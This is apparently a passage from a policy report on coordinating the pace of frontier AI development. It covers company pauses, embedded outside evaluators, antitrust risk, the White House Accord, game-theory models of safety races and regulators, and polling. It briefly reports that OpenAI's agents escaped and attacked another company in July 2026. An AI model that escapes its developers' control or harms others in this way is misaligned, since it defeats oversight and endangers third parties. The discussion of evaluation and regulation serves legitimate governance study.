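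If a leading model lasts about six months before a better one replaces it, giving up six weeks is a real sacrifice, because that is nearly a quarter of the model's life. But both of OpenAI's pauses followed escapes, when continuing might have caused another. They show that a developer will stop to repair its own systems, but not that it would wait a year for safety research in general to catch up, which is closer to what Amodei wants. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company has given up by pausing, because it can move the idle computers to another project.

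### How much the evaluators can see

Anthropic began to keep its promise in October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

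Amodei had said that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. In practice, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may challenge a redaction in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared trade secrets would leak.

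Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but thinks it has not entirely held up in practice. Even a company that has done nothing wrong has intellectual property to protect, and some of that information may be relevant to judging whether a model is dangerous. He is more critical of the required risk reports, because a developer could satisfy the rule while revealing little. He notes that Anthropic has already written one framework for California's law and kept another as its own policy.

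Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, doubts that the arrangement can work without a government behind it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) discusses Amodei's comparison with banks, where official supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff. The law puts those supervisors there, and a bank that defies them faces heavy fines, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

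Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises jobs for beginners at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply to join the company, and may avoid antagonizing it before then. If they earn as much as the staff, the money may come from people who have invested in Anthropic. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit could have cost Andersen far more than the audit fee.

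METR told reporters that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, replies that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. That connection is a reason to check METR's work, but it doesn't show that Anthropic controls the findings.

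The consulting company Accenture is a harder case. Anthropic will pay it directly for evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture had formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell Claude to large companies. Anthropic accepts that the money for evaluation should eventually come from a common pool or from governments.

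Karpf wrote in September that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. The sequel makes that charge less convincing, since it calls for compulsory evaluators and tests, and Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". But rules with legal force can also fail. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from government supervisors, who had found many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

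### What inspection adds to a promise

Developers face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, so an agreement to show restraint can hold even though trust couldn't sustain it if they played only once. Suppose two developers agree to be careful, and each will race from then on if it catches the other cheating. With the same payoffs as before, keeping the agreement earns 3 a round. Cheating earns 4 a round until the rival finds out, and 1 a round afterwards. A firm does better to keep the agreement if there is at least a one in three chance that the race will still be undecided when the rival finds out.

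If there is a 10% chance each month that the race ends, inspectors have up to ten months to discover a secret training run. If the chance is 30%, they have only three. They also have less time when a lead is more valuable. If racing alone earns 10 a round instead of 4, the chance that the race is still going when they discover the run must be at least seven in nine, rather than one in three. With a 10% monthly chance of the race ending, that gives them two months. Embedded evaluators could meet any of these deadlines if they saw all of a company's training. They wouldn't need to punish anyone, because the other developers would do that by racing again.

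Economists use the same reasoning to explain cartels, which are groups of companies that agree to limit competition. A price-fixing cartel also lasts longer if it has few members and they can see what the others charge. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, who reviewed the research in 2006, found that cartels lasted about five years on average, longer than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Newcomers and changing conditions threatened cartels more than secret cheating did. New developers and changing conditions are common in AI, so a pact might fail despite good inspection if a new developer caught up or the agreed limits went out of date.

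### Why a promise to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They condemn the worst agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering justifications. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

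Safety doesn't fit easily on that scale. In 1978 the Supreme Court decided *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, about a code of ethics that stopped engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider this defence, holding that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". If competition harms the public in some industry, Congress has to make the exception.

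Like the engineers' argument, the argument for pacing AI starts from the claim that competition makes people careless. The Court said that public safety did not alter its analysis, though a falling bridge can kill people who never hired the engineer. A defender of pacing could argue that customers' choices can't be relied on to reward care in AI, because its worst accidents would hurt people who never bought it. Since the same was true of bridges, that argument is better suited to Congress than to a judge.

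Antitrust law still permits a good deal of cooperation. The antitrust agencies have said that companies may share information about cyberattacks. A 1984 law limits the damages companies face over joint research if they register it with the government, and Congress later extended similar protection to organisations that set standards. An agreement to publish comparable test results would even help competition by giving buyers more information. A promise that nobody will train a larger model before next summer is much riskier, since a court may see it as a limit on output. Much of the inspection and sharing in Amodei's plan could therefore go ahead, but the slowdown itself is at legal risk.

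The plan's commercial appeal makes the antitrust problem worse. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". For someone worried about the race, that is the reason to coordinate, but a lawyer for the developers' customers could read it as an admission that no company would have to fear losing business by offering customers less.

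### A request, a lawsuit and an accord

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety, but OpenAI disagreed that one was necessary. Altman said work on common safety requirements could begin without an exemption, and his chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Both positions can be right, because discussing safety tests carries much less legal risk than agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

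AI companies nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had already said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers and smaller technology companies also had doubts.

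A promise from the antitrust agencies not to sue would protect the developers only from the agencies. Private plaintiffs can also sue and collect three times their losses. Congress could exempt the developers from both kinds of suit. The president may also be able to protect them, because the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of protective equipment. The administration describes the request as moat-digging, meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, so the obstacle is political as much as legal.

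Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California on 18 September, six days after the essay. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They argue that the executives' public replies to Amodei formed an agreement to go more slowly than competition would have required. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, and the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying of that kind since 1961.

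The damages could be large. If 30 million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month for six months, to take invented figures, the loss would be $360 million and the tripled damages $1.08 billion. But the plaintiffs would first have to prove that there was an agreement, and "Dario is right" doesn't commit Musk to anything. They would also have to show that the agreement harmed them, which is harder the less the companies have slowed down, and Anthropic and OpenAI both launched major models within weeks.

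SpaceX's AI business tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move its dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling is procedural and doesn't settle whether a public exchange of support for slowing down can break the law.

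On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Under the accord, each company sets up controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards.

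The Accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Accord may still spread outside audits to companies that hadn't promised them, such as Meta. Its signatories left open the possibility of turning the commitments into law.

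News of an FTC investigation broke the next day. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency had opened it earlier in the year and expected to demand information from the three organizations within weeks. The investigation concerns dangers to consumers under the law against unfair or deceptive practices, not the proposed slowdown. According to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*, an unnamed official said that nothing in the investigation should stop America from winning the race and that the agency wasn't telling the companies to stop.

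### The case for leaving competition alone

The plaintiffs, the administration and several smaller companies suspect that a pact would protect its members better than it would protect the public. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the subscribers' case, thinks AI could kill everyone, so he doesn't want safety to depend on "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argues that a small group with shared commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology under an antitrust waiver.

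*Il Foglio* explains the suspicion with the economic concept of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic has accepted embedded evaluators and wants governments to impose them on everyone else. A restriction that would handicap Anthropic if no other company followed it becomes an advantage if smaller competitors find it harder to bear. *Il Foglio* sees Amodei as both the Baptist and the bootlegger in the economist Bruce Yandle's classic example, in which Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them because they were good for business.

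A rule can be good even if its supporters have mixed motives. Sunday closing laws, for example, may reduce drinking no matter who profits from them. But mixed motives are a reason to look closely at a rule's details, such as whether it exempts small developers. Another problem with an agreed slowdown is that if everyone waits, a company that is three months ahead stays three months ahead. Its competitors have less chance to overtake it, and customers lose whatever those competitors would have offered.

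The history of car pollution strengthens this suspicion. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing smog-reducing devices. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem. They settled without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain such work. A safety pact between AI developers could go wrong in the same way if its members agreed that none would adopt a safeguard until all found it convenient.

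Competitors also have a reason to expose one another's failures. Hugging Face published its own timeline of the July attack, so the public didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account. Companies that meet every month to agree on standards may be more reluctant to embarrass each other. Karpf, citing the former FTC chair Lina Khan, would rather the government use its existing powers to hold each company responsible for the harm it causes.

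This is a strong case against letting incumbents set the pace in private, but a weaker one for the present arrangement, because the July attack and the later escape happened while the companies were competing freely. Someone also has to enforce each company's responsibility, and the Accord gives nobody that power. The FTC may not want it, since it isn't telling the companies to stop.

The two sides disagree less about safety talks than about speed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. They object to the terms on which rivals meet and to who supervises them.

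### What stockbrokers can teach a standards authority

A planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be a self-regulatory body for developers, an organisation that an industry sets up to write and apply rules for its own members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American stockbrokers. It examines more than 3,000 firms, which fund it through fees, and can fine, suspend or expel them.

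FINRA must submit its rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it. The SEC publishes the rules for comment and must approve most of them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so a broker it expels loses its business.

Supervision also helps with antitrust law. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed a Texas broker to sue the New York Stock Exchange for cutting his direct telephone lines to its members without giving a reason. The Court ruled this way partly because the SEC had no power to review the Exchange's decision. In 1975 it rejected a suit over fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC authority over them and the SEC was using it. By that logic, a common speed limit for developers would have the best chance of surviving an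 antitrust suit if Congress gave a public agency the power to approve, change or reject it, which would also give the public a say in the limit.

Even a supervised industry body can put its members' interests first. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and made investors pay more. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing those dealers. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to do so, and it agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

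Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because Nasdaq's prices were public. Training runs are private, so outsiders would be much less likely to notice if an AI authority went easy on its members. The authority would also have about six large members instead of 3,000, so it would depend on each of them as heavily as a private verifier depends on its clients. Unless a law made membership compulsory, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave.

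## When does outside pressure make safety pay?

Laws, boycotts and standards bodies change developers' behavior only if careful work benefits developers more than careless work. Since 2019, The Anh Han of Teesside University, in England, and various co-authors have built mathematical models of when that happens. The first models included only developers. Later ones added users, journalists and regulators, who have their own reasons to cut corners.

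Nobody has fitted these models to data about AI companies, and their numbers are illustrative. The models can show which conditions matter and how they interact, but not how likely a real developer is to behave well. Han co-wrote all the papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between rival teams would be.

### Copying whatever pays

Ordinary game theory usually deals with players who work out their best move, while evolutionary game theory deals with players who copy others. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) recounts that John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the field in 1973 to explain contests between animals. A way of fighting spreads if the animals that use it leave more offspring, and a practice spreads among companies if those that use it earn more and others imitate them.

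In a typical model, a firm compares its average earnings with those of another firm picked at random. If the two earn the same, it has a 50% chance of switching to the other's strategy, and the chance rises as the other's advantage grows. In one common setting, the chance is 73% when the other firm earns 10 points more. Firms also occasionally try a strategy at random. Researchers then calculate how much time the population spends in each pattern of behaviour.

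If there are only two strategies, the one that earns more on average when half the population uses each is more likely to take over.

### A race in which carelessness is faster

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers racing to dominate a field through AI. In its main example, a careful developer needs 100 rounds of work to finish, while a careless one works 1.5 times as fast and needs only 67. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, and developers that finish together share it. Developers also earn a little each round, and careful ones pay a little extra for safety, but these amounts hardly matter next to the prize. A careless developer has a probability *p* of a disaster that makes it lose everything it has earned.

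Dividing the prize by the number of rounds gives each developer's approximate earnings per round:

| This developer | Its rival | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 |
| Careful | Careless | 0 |
| Careless | Careful | 150 × (1 − *p*) |
| Careless | Careless | 75 × (1 − *p*) |

Suppose the risk of disaster is 60%. Against a careful rival, a developer earns 60 by being careless and 50 by being careful. Against a careless rival, it earns 30 by being careless and 0 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer earns more by being careless whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 when they would each earn 50 if both were careful.

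The dilemma disappears at other levels of risk. Two careful developers earn more than two careless ones if 50 is greater than 75 × (1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is above 33%. But care spreads by imitation only if careful developers earn more than careless ones in a population split evenly between them. In that population, careful developers average 25 and careless ones average 112.5 × (1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 78%.

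These two thresholds divide races into three regions. Above 78%, developers are careful out of self-interest. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. Below 33%, carelessness spreads and developers as a group gain from it, because they reach the prize sooner and seldom lose it. A bigger speed advantage raises both thresholds. If careless work were three times as fast, the thresholds would be 67% and 89%.

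More competitors make the problem worse, because a single careless team can take the prize from all the careful ones, and a larger group is more likely to include a careless team. As the number of teams grows, the dilemma zone expands until no level of risk is high enough to make developers careful without outside pressure.

When the prize is distant, careful developers usually prosper. If winning would take a million rounds, for example, everyday income matters more than the prize. Safety then depends mostly on the risk of getting caught and on developers that start out careful and copy their rival's last move. In a short race, such retaliation comes too late to help. A company that expects automated research to settle the contest within a few years is in something like a short race, even if its forecast is wrong.

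The dilemma zone may be smaller than it looks, because it rests on the assumption that a careful developer gets nothing when its careless rival suffers a disaster. If the careful developer got the prize instead, the upper threshold would fall from 78% to about 54%. A careful company may be well placed to pick up its rival's customers after a disaster, unless the disaster turns the public against the whole industry.

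### Penalties, pledges and people outside the race

A regulator could punish carelessness to remedy the dilemma zone, but punishing it everywhere would also stop it where the risk is below 33% and developers gain by going fast. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) call this over-regulation in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. A regulator can't easily avoid it, because early in a technology's life nobody knows how risky it is.

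One proposed alternative is a voluntary pledge. Before a race, two developers can promise each other to be careful, and the promise counts only if both make it. If one then breaks the promise, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that never made the promise is not punished.

The strategy that does best in much of the dilemma zone is to offer the pledge, keep it if the rival pledges too, punish cheats, and race if the rival refuses. It works because a developer that pledges never has to be careful alone. Ignoring the small costs, such a developer earns 50 with others using the same strategy and 75 × (1 − *p*) with those that refuse, while a developer that always refuses earns 75 × (1 − *p*) with everyone. Pledging therefore earns more than refusing when the risk is above 33%, which is the same threshold above which care is better for the group.

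Pledges still need penalties for breaking them. In the simulations, cheating persisted when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. Anthropic paid no fine when it dropped its promise to pause, and nobody can enforce the White House Accord in court. A pledge between two developers is also simpler than one among six, and Han and colleagues left larger agreements to later work.

A bigger problem with the argument about over-regulation is that it counts only developers' losses. In this example, a penalty is therefore excessive even at a 30% chance of disaster, a risk nobody would want a technology company to run. Han and colleagues also tried sharing the damage among all the racers, which left the thresholds for a short race unchanged, but people outside the race still lost nothing.

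If every disaster harms outsiders ten times as much as it harms the developer, care becomes better for society as a whole when the risk is above about 3%, rather than 33%. The dilemma zone then runs from 3% to 78%, which leaves hardly any room for over-regulation. Developers still gain from voluntary pledges only when the risk is above 33%, so between 3% and 33% they would decline to pledge and carry on without taking care, putting everyone else at risk.

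*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to think outsiders matter less than this. Many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on developers and their immediate users, whereas a country's nuclear weapons seldom harm it by accident. If so, self-interest would do more to make developers act safely. But when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, they attacked another company, and a biological weapon made with a model's help would threaten people whether or not they used the model.

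### Regulators who gain nothing by working

The models discussed so far assume that punishment is automatic. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) instead treats regulators as players who can do their job or only appear to, and adds users who decide whether to adopt AI.

Making a product safe costs the developer 0.5, and the fine for an unsafe one is 1.5. The developer pays the fine only if the user adopts the product and the regulator is really working. Safety therefore pays when the share of users who adopt, multiplied by the share of regulators who work, exceeds one third (0.5 / 1.5). If half the regulators work, developers comply when 80% of users adopt, which gives 40%, but not when 60% do, which gives 30%.

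A regulator earns the same income whether or not it works, but working costs it 0.5. Idle regulators therefore always do better, and others copy them until none is working. The size of the fine then makes no difference, because nobody imposes it. Users who would be harmed by unsafe products don't buy them, and users who would still gain something keep buying them.

Alalawi and colleagues tried paying regulators a reward for each unsafe developer they caught. In some cases, this produced a cycle in which regulators went to work and developers became careful. With nobody left to catch, the regulators stopped working until developers became careless again.

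A better solution was for users to adopt AI only when the regulator had a good record. An idle regulator then loses the payoff of 4 it would have received from each of these users. Once developers comply, regulating properly is worthwhile if more than one user in eight follows this rule, because 4 times that share exceeds the 0.5 cost of regulating. If proper regulation costs 5 instead, it isn't worthwhile even when every user follows the rule. Testing frontier models is expensive, so Alalawi and colleagues want governments to build up their own expertise and subsidise promising evaluators.

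Government agencies don't normally earn money each time someone uses a product, so this part of the model fits private auditors better. A legislature could still play the role of the demanding users for a public agency, but it would have to check whether the agency's inspections find anything and tie the agency's budget or leadership to the results.

### What journalists have to get right

Users can reward good regulators or good developers only if they know which ones are good. News coverage has changed companies' behaviour before. In 2024 a Vox investigation found that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* and ask whether the media could keep AI safe without any government regulation.

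In the model, a developer earns 0.4 from each sale and pays 0.1 to be safe. Users gain 0.4 from a safe product and lose 0.8 from an unsafe one. They can buy everything, buy nothing, or follow one of two news outlets. The good outlet investigates and is right about a developer 90% of the time, but costs the user 0.05. The bad one is free but no more accurate than a coin toss.

Readers of the good outlet buy from a safe developer 90% of the time and from an unsafe one 10% of the time. Being safe therefore earns the developer an extra 0.32 (80% of 0.4) per reader. No one else gives it any reason to be safe. Since safety costs 0.1, it pays if more than 31% of users read the good outlet. If that outlet were right only 70% of the time, the threshold would rise to 63%. If it were right less than 62.5% of the time, safety wouldn't pay even if every user read it.

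Good journalism also tends to lose its subscribers. With these numbers, once about 88% of developers are safe, users save money by cancelling their subscriptions and buying every product. Unsafe development then becomes profitable again, and users resubscribe after enough bad experiences. The market can also collapse, with every developer unsafe and nobody buying. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% of them led to this collapse. Smaller simulated populations usually escaped it because someone eventually tried a different strategy.

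Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, drop the assumption that a good outlet always exists. In their model, commentators investigate only if the expected benefit to their reputation exceeds the cost. Suppose a correct verdict improves a commentator's reputation by 1, a wrong one damages it by 1, and a guess is wrong half the time. If everybody is listening, investigating is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 more than guessing, so commentators will do it if it costs 0.5 but not if it costs 5. Even if a correct verdict improved their reputation by 5, investigating would be worth only 3 more than guessing, which is still less than the cost of 5.

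By the same formula, investigating is worth little when dangers are rare. If 99% of models are harmless, a commentator who calls every model safe is wrong 1% of the time, and investigating is worth only 0.06 even when a correct verdict earns 5. Journalists who want readers have little commercial reason to look for the unlikely flaw that could cause a catastrophe.

Commentators can also investigate the regulator instead of the developer. When they report accurately on developers, users can rely on those reports, and regulators have no reason to do their job. When they report on regulators, everyone can end up doing their job, provided that the regulator's income exceeds its costs and the fine exceeds the cost of safety. For frontier AI, watching the regulator looks more practical, because a reporter can find out whether an agency has enough staff and has ever blocked a release, but can't judge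 a secret training run.

### Checking now and then

Most people use an AI product many times, so they can learn from experience. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a user who meets the same developer ten times. The developer earns 4 from each use. Safety costs it 0.5 per use, and the penalty for being unsafe is only 0.1, too little to deter the developer.

Users who check the product stop using it after one bad experience. An unsafe developer therefore earns 3.9 from a checker only once, an average of 0.39 per round over the ten rounds, but 3.9 every round from a user who never checks. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from either. If a share *k* of users check and the rest always buy, the unsafe developer averages 3.9 − 3.51*k* per round. The safe developer earns more when *k* is above about 11%.

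A small minority of vigilant customers can therefore protect everyone else, and they don't have to check every time. One strategy in the model is to check until the product has been safe three times in a row and then check a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, a customer using this strategy checks fewer than five times on average.

The minority survives only if the cost of checking is low. At a very low cost, developers became safe and stayed safe. At a cost of 0.5, against a benefit of 4 from a safe product, safe and unsafe periods alternated. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and the users eventually left. Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. These populations kept a wider mix of habits, and safety lasted at higher checking costs, though it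 usually collapsed at a cost of 2.

A penalty larger than the cost of safety can keep developers acting safely even if no user checks. In this model, though, the penalty is automatic, so someone other than users must detect unsafe behavior.

This result is most relevant to everyday failures, such as bad code or invented facts. A business can check whether Claude's code works, but not whether Claude would help a stranger make a toxin. Abandoning a product after its first failure also isn't much use if that failure is a catastrophe. Professional evaluators have to check for such dangers in advance.

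### Paying private regulators to stay alert

The regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose would create such evaluators. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used the race model to study how a government should pay them. A private regulator can either invest in good tests, which cost it 1 per developer and catch 60% of careless developers, or do nothing and catch nobody. Developers see which kind of regulator they face before deciding how careful to be. The race is in the dilemma zone, with a 60% risk of disaster.

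If the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 for each careless developer they catch, in the long run every regulator is idle and every developer is careless. Developers are careful when they face a good regulator, so a good regulator catches nobody and loses 1, while an idle one loses nothing.

The scheme that works pays every regulator 1.2 and takes the money back if the regulator misses a careless developer. A regulator that spends 1 on good tests deters carelessness and keeps its payment, making a profit of 0.2. If it doesn't run those tests, it attracts careless developers, fails to catch them and ends up with nothing. The payment only has to exceed the cost of the tests. Bova and colleagues call these vigilant incentives, and the FRONTIER Act would create a similar incentive by threatening the licence of a verifier that misses a serious flaw.

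But the government has to discover what the regulator missed, as it always does in the model. If it discovered only one in ten missed cases, an idle regulator would keep its payment nine times out of ten, and the payment would have to exceed 10 before good tests were worth buying. The government would therefore need its own testers or random second inspections for flaws that may stay hidden until a disaster.

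Larger payments also keep good regulators active where risks are low, which slows harmless development. Bova and colleagues accept this slowdown when accidents would badly harm outsiders. They conclude that when nobody knows the true risk, a regulatory market with vigilant incentives balances excessive risk and over-regulation better than direct government regulation does.

### What the models leave out

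The race and regulation models typically contain 50 or 100 developers, each copying whoever is doing well, whereas the American frontier has six. Bova and colleagues concede that a few large companies may plan ahead instead of imitating each other. Planning could improve safety, because a company that foresees retaliation has more reason to keep an agreement. But it could also help a company wait out a regulator that is running short of money. Han reports that the dilemma shrinks when some developers have far more connections and influence than others, so a small industry with one or two admired leaders might do better than the basic model predicts.

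Firms in these models also learn from better evidence than real firms have. They compare average earnings that already include the chance of disaster, while real companies see only what has happened so far. If each careless release carries a 5% risk of disaster, there is a 60% chance that ten in a row will go well, and the companies that made them will look like the ones to copy. The industry could learn its mistake from an ordinary accident, but not from an irreversible one. The models treat a disaster as just a low score, after which the firms carry on.

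In the models, fines, budgets and the cost of safety are fixed, so nobody can lobby to change them. In the example with users and regulators, a developer would save 0.5 on each sale without the fine, so it would pay up to that much to remove it. A developer has more to gain from weakening a more effective rule.

The model also leaves out foreign governments. It assumes that regulators can reach every developer and that no official worries about a rival state letting its own companies race. In the short race, a careless developer outside the regulators' reach wins the prize ahead of the careful ones that obey.

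### What follows for the four views

The race model supports part of the case that markets escape control. It shows how companies that would all be better off being careful can still end up careless, and the regulator model shows how a law can fail without being repealed. But in both models a modest change in payoffs is enough to reverse the result. Lindblom argued that governments would be afraid to make such changes. These models can't test that claim because they include no government that could lose investment or an election.

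Penalties work when they are larger than the cost of safety and somebody reliably imposes them. Reliable enforcement is the harder condition to meet. A legislature that triples a fine but leaves the enforcing agency without staff has changed nothing. It would do better to fund the agency and check whether it does its job.

None of the models includes a citizens' assembly. But whether the threshold is 33% or 3% depends on how heavily society weighs harm to people outside the industry, which an assembly could judge. An assembly could also review the regulator's record in public. Neither the judgement nor the review would change a developer's earnings unless a government or enough customers acted on it.

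The pledge model is encouraging for those who want developers to restrain themselves. It requires neither altruism nor a law that covers everyone, only a promise that lapses if the rival refuses and that developers would lose something by breaking. But developers would be promising to avoid only the risks that are bad for developers. If a risk is worth taking for every company in the race but not for anyone else, even companies that always keep their promises will take it.

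## Do voters' wishes become law?

The formal models take fines and regulators' budgets as given. In the United States, elected legislators set both, and most of their constituents say they want stricter rules for AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI since 2025, but Congress has not.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In late September 2026, 86% of American adults supported making AI companies "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This result is more convincing because the question mentioned a drawback, which many polls leave out. Support falls a little when the trade-off is more specific. When Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults that month whether it mattered more to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the rest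 of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do next. Some 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down for the same purpose. Another 14% preferred the present pace and 5% a faster one, as the Arabic-language news site El Balad reported. Reuters and Ipsos found much less support for slowing down or stopping, with 55% calling a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing. But nearly a third of their respondents were unsure or didn't answer, while almost everyone in Quinnipiac's poll chose an option. Among people who took a side, about 80% favoured stopping or slowing down in both polls.

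*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Because the proposed pause covers both, someone who only objects to a nearby data centre could support it without any view on AI safety.

Half of the 1,502 registered voters in another September poll said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about, as Gold reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). The pollsters ran the survey for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom the AI industry had spent millions to keep out of Congress. Bores had good reason to want AI to look important to voters, which makes the low ranking more believable.

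### Why 86% support may not move a legislator

A legislator cares about how many people would change their vote over an issue. If 86% of a district's voters want stricter AI rules and 1% of those voters would switch candidates over it, a legislator who opposes the rules loses 0.86% of the vote. An advertising campaign by the other side might lose the legislator more than that.

In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that compete over AI policy. This suggests that AI had become more important to voters, but voters can call any number of things a major factor, and the question included data centres, which many people blame for higher electricity bills. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI hadn't decided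 people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

Voters who did care about AI had trouble telling which party to choose. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, but few people saw either party as better at handling it (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). When Quinnipiac asked people to choose a party and recorded "no difference" only if they volunteered it, Democrats led 42% to 29% (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026).

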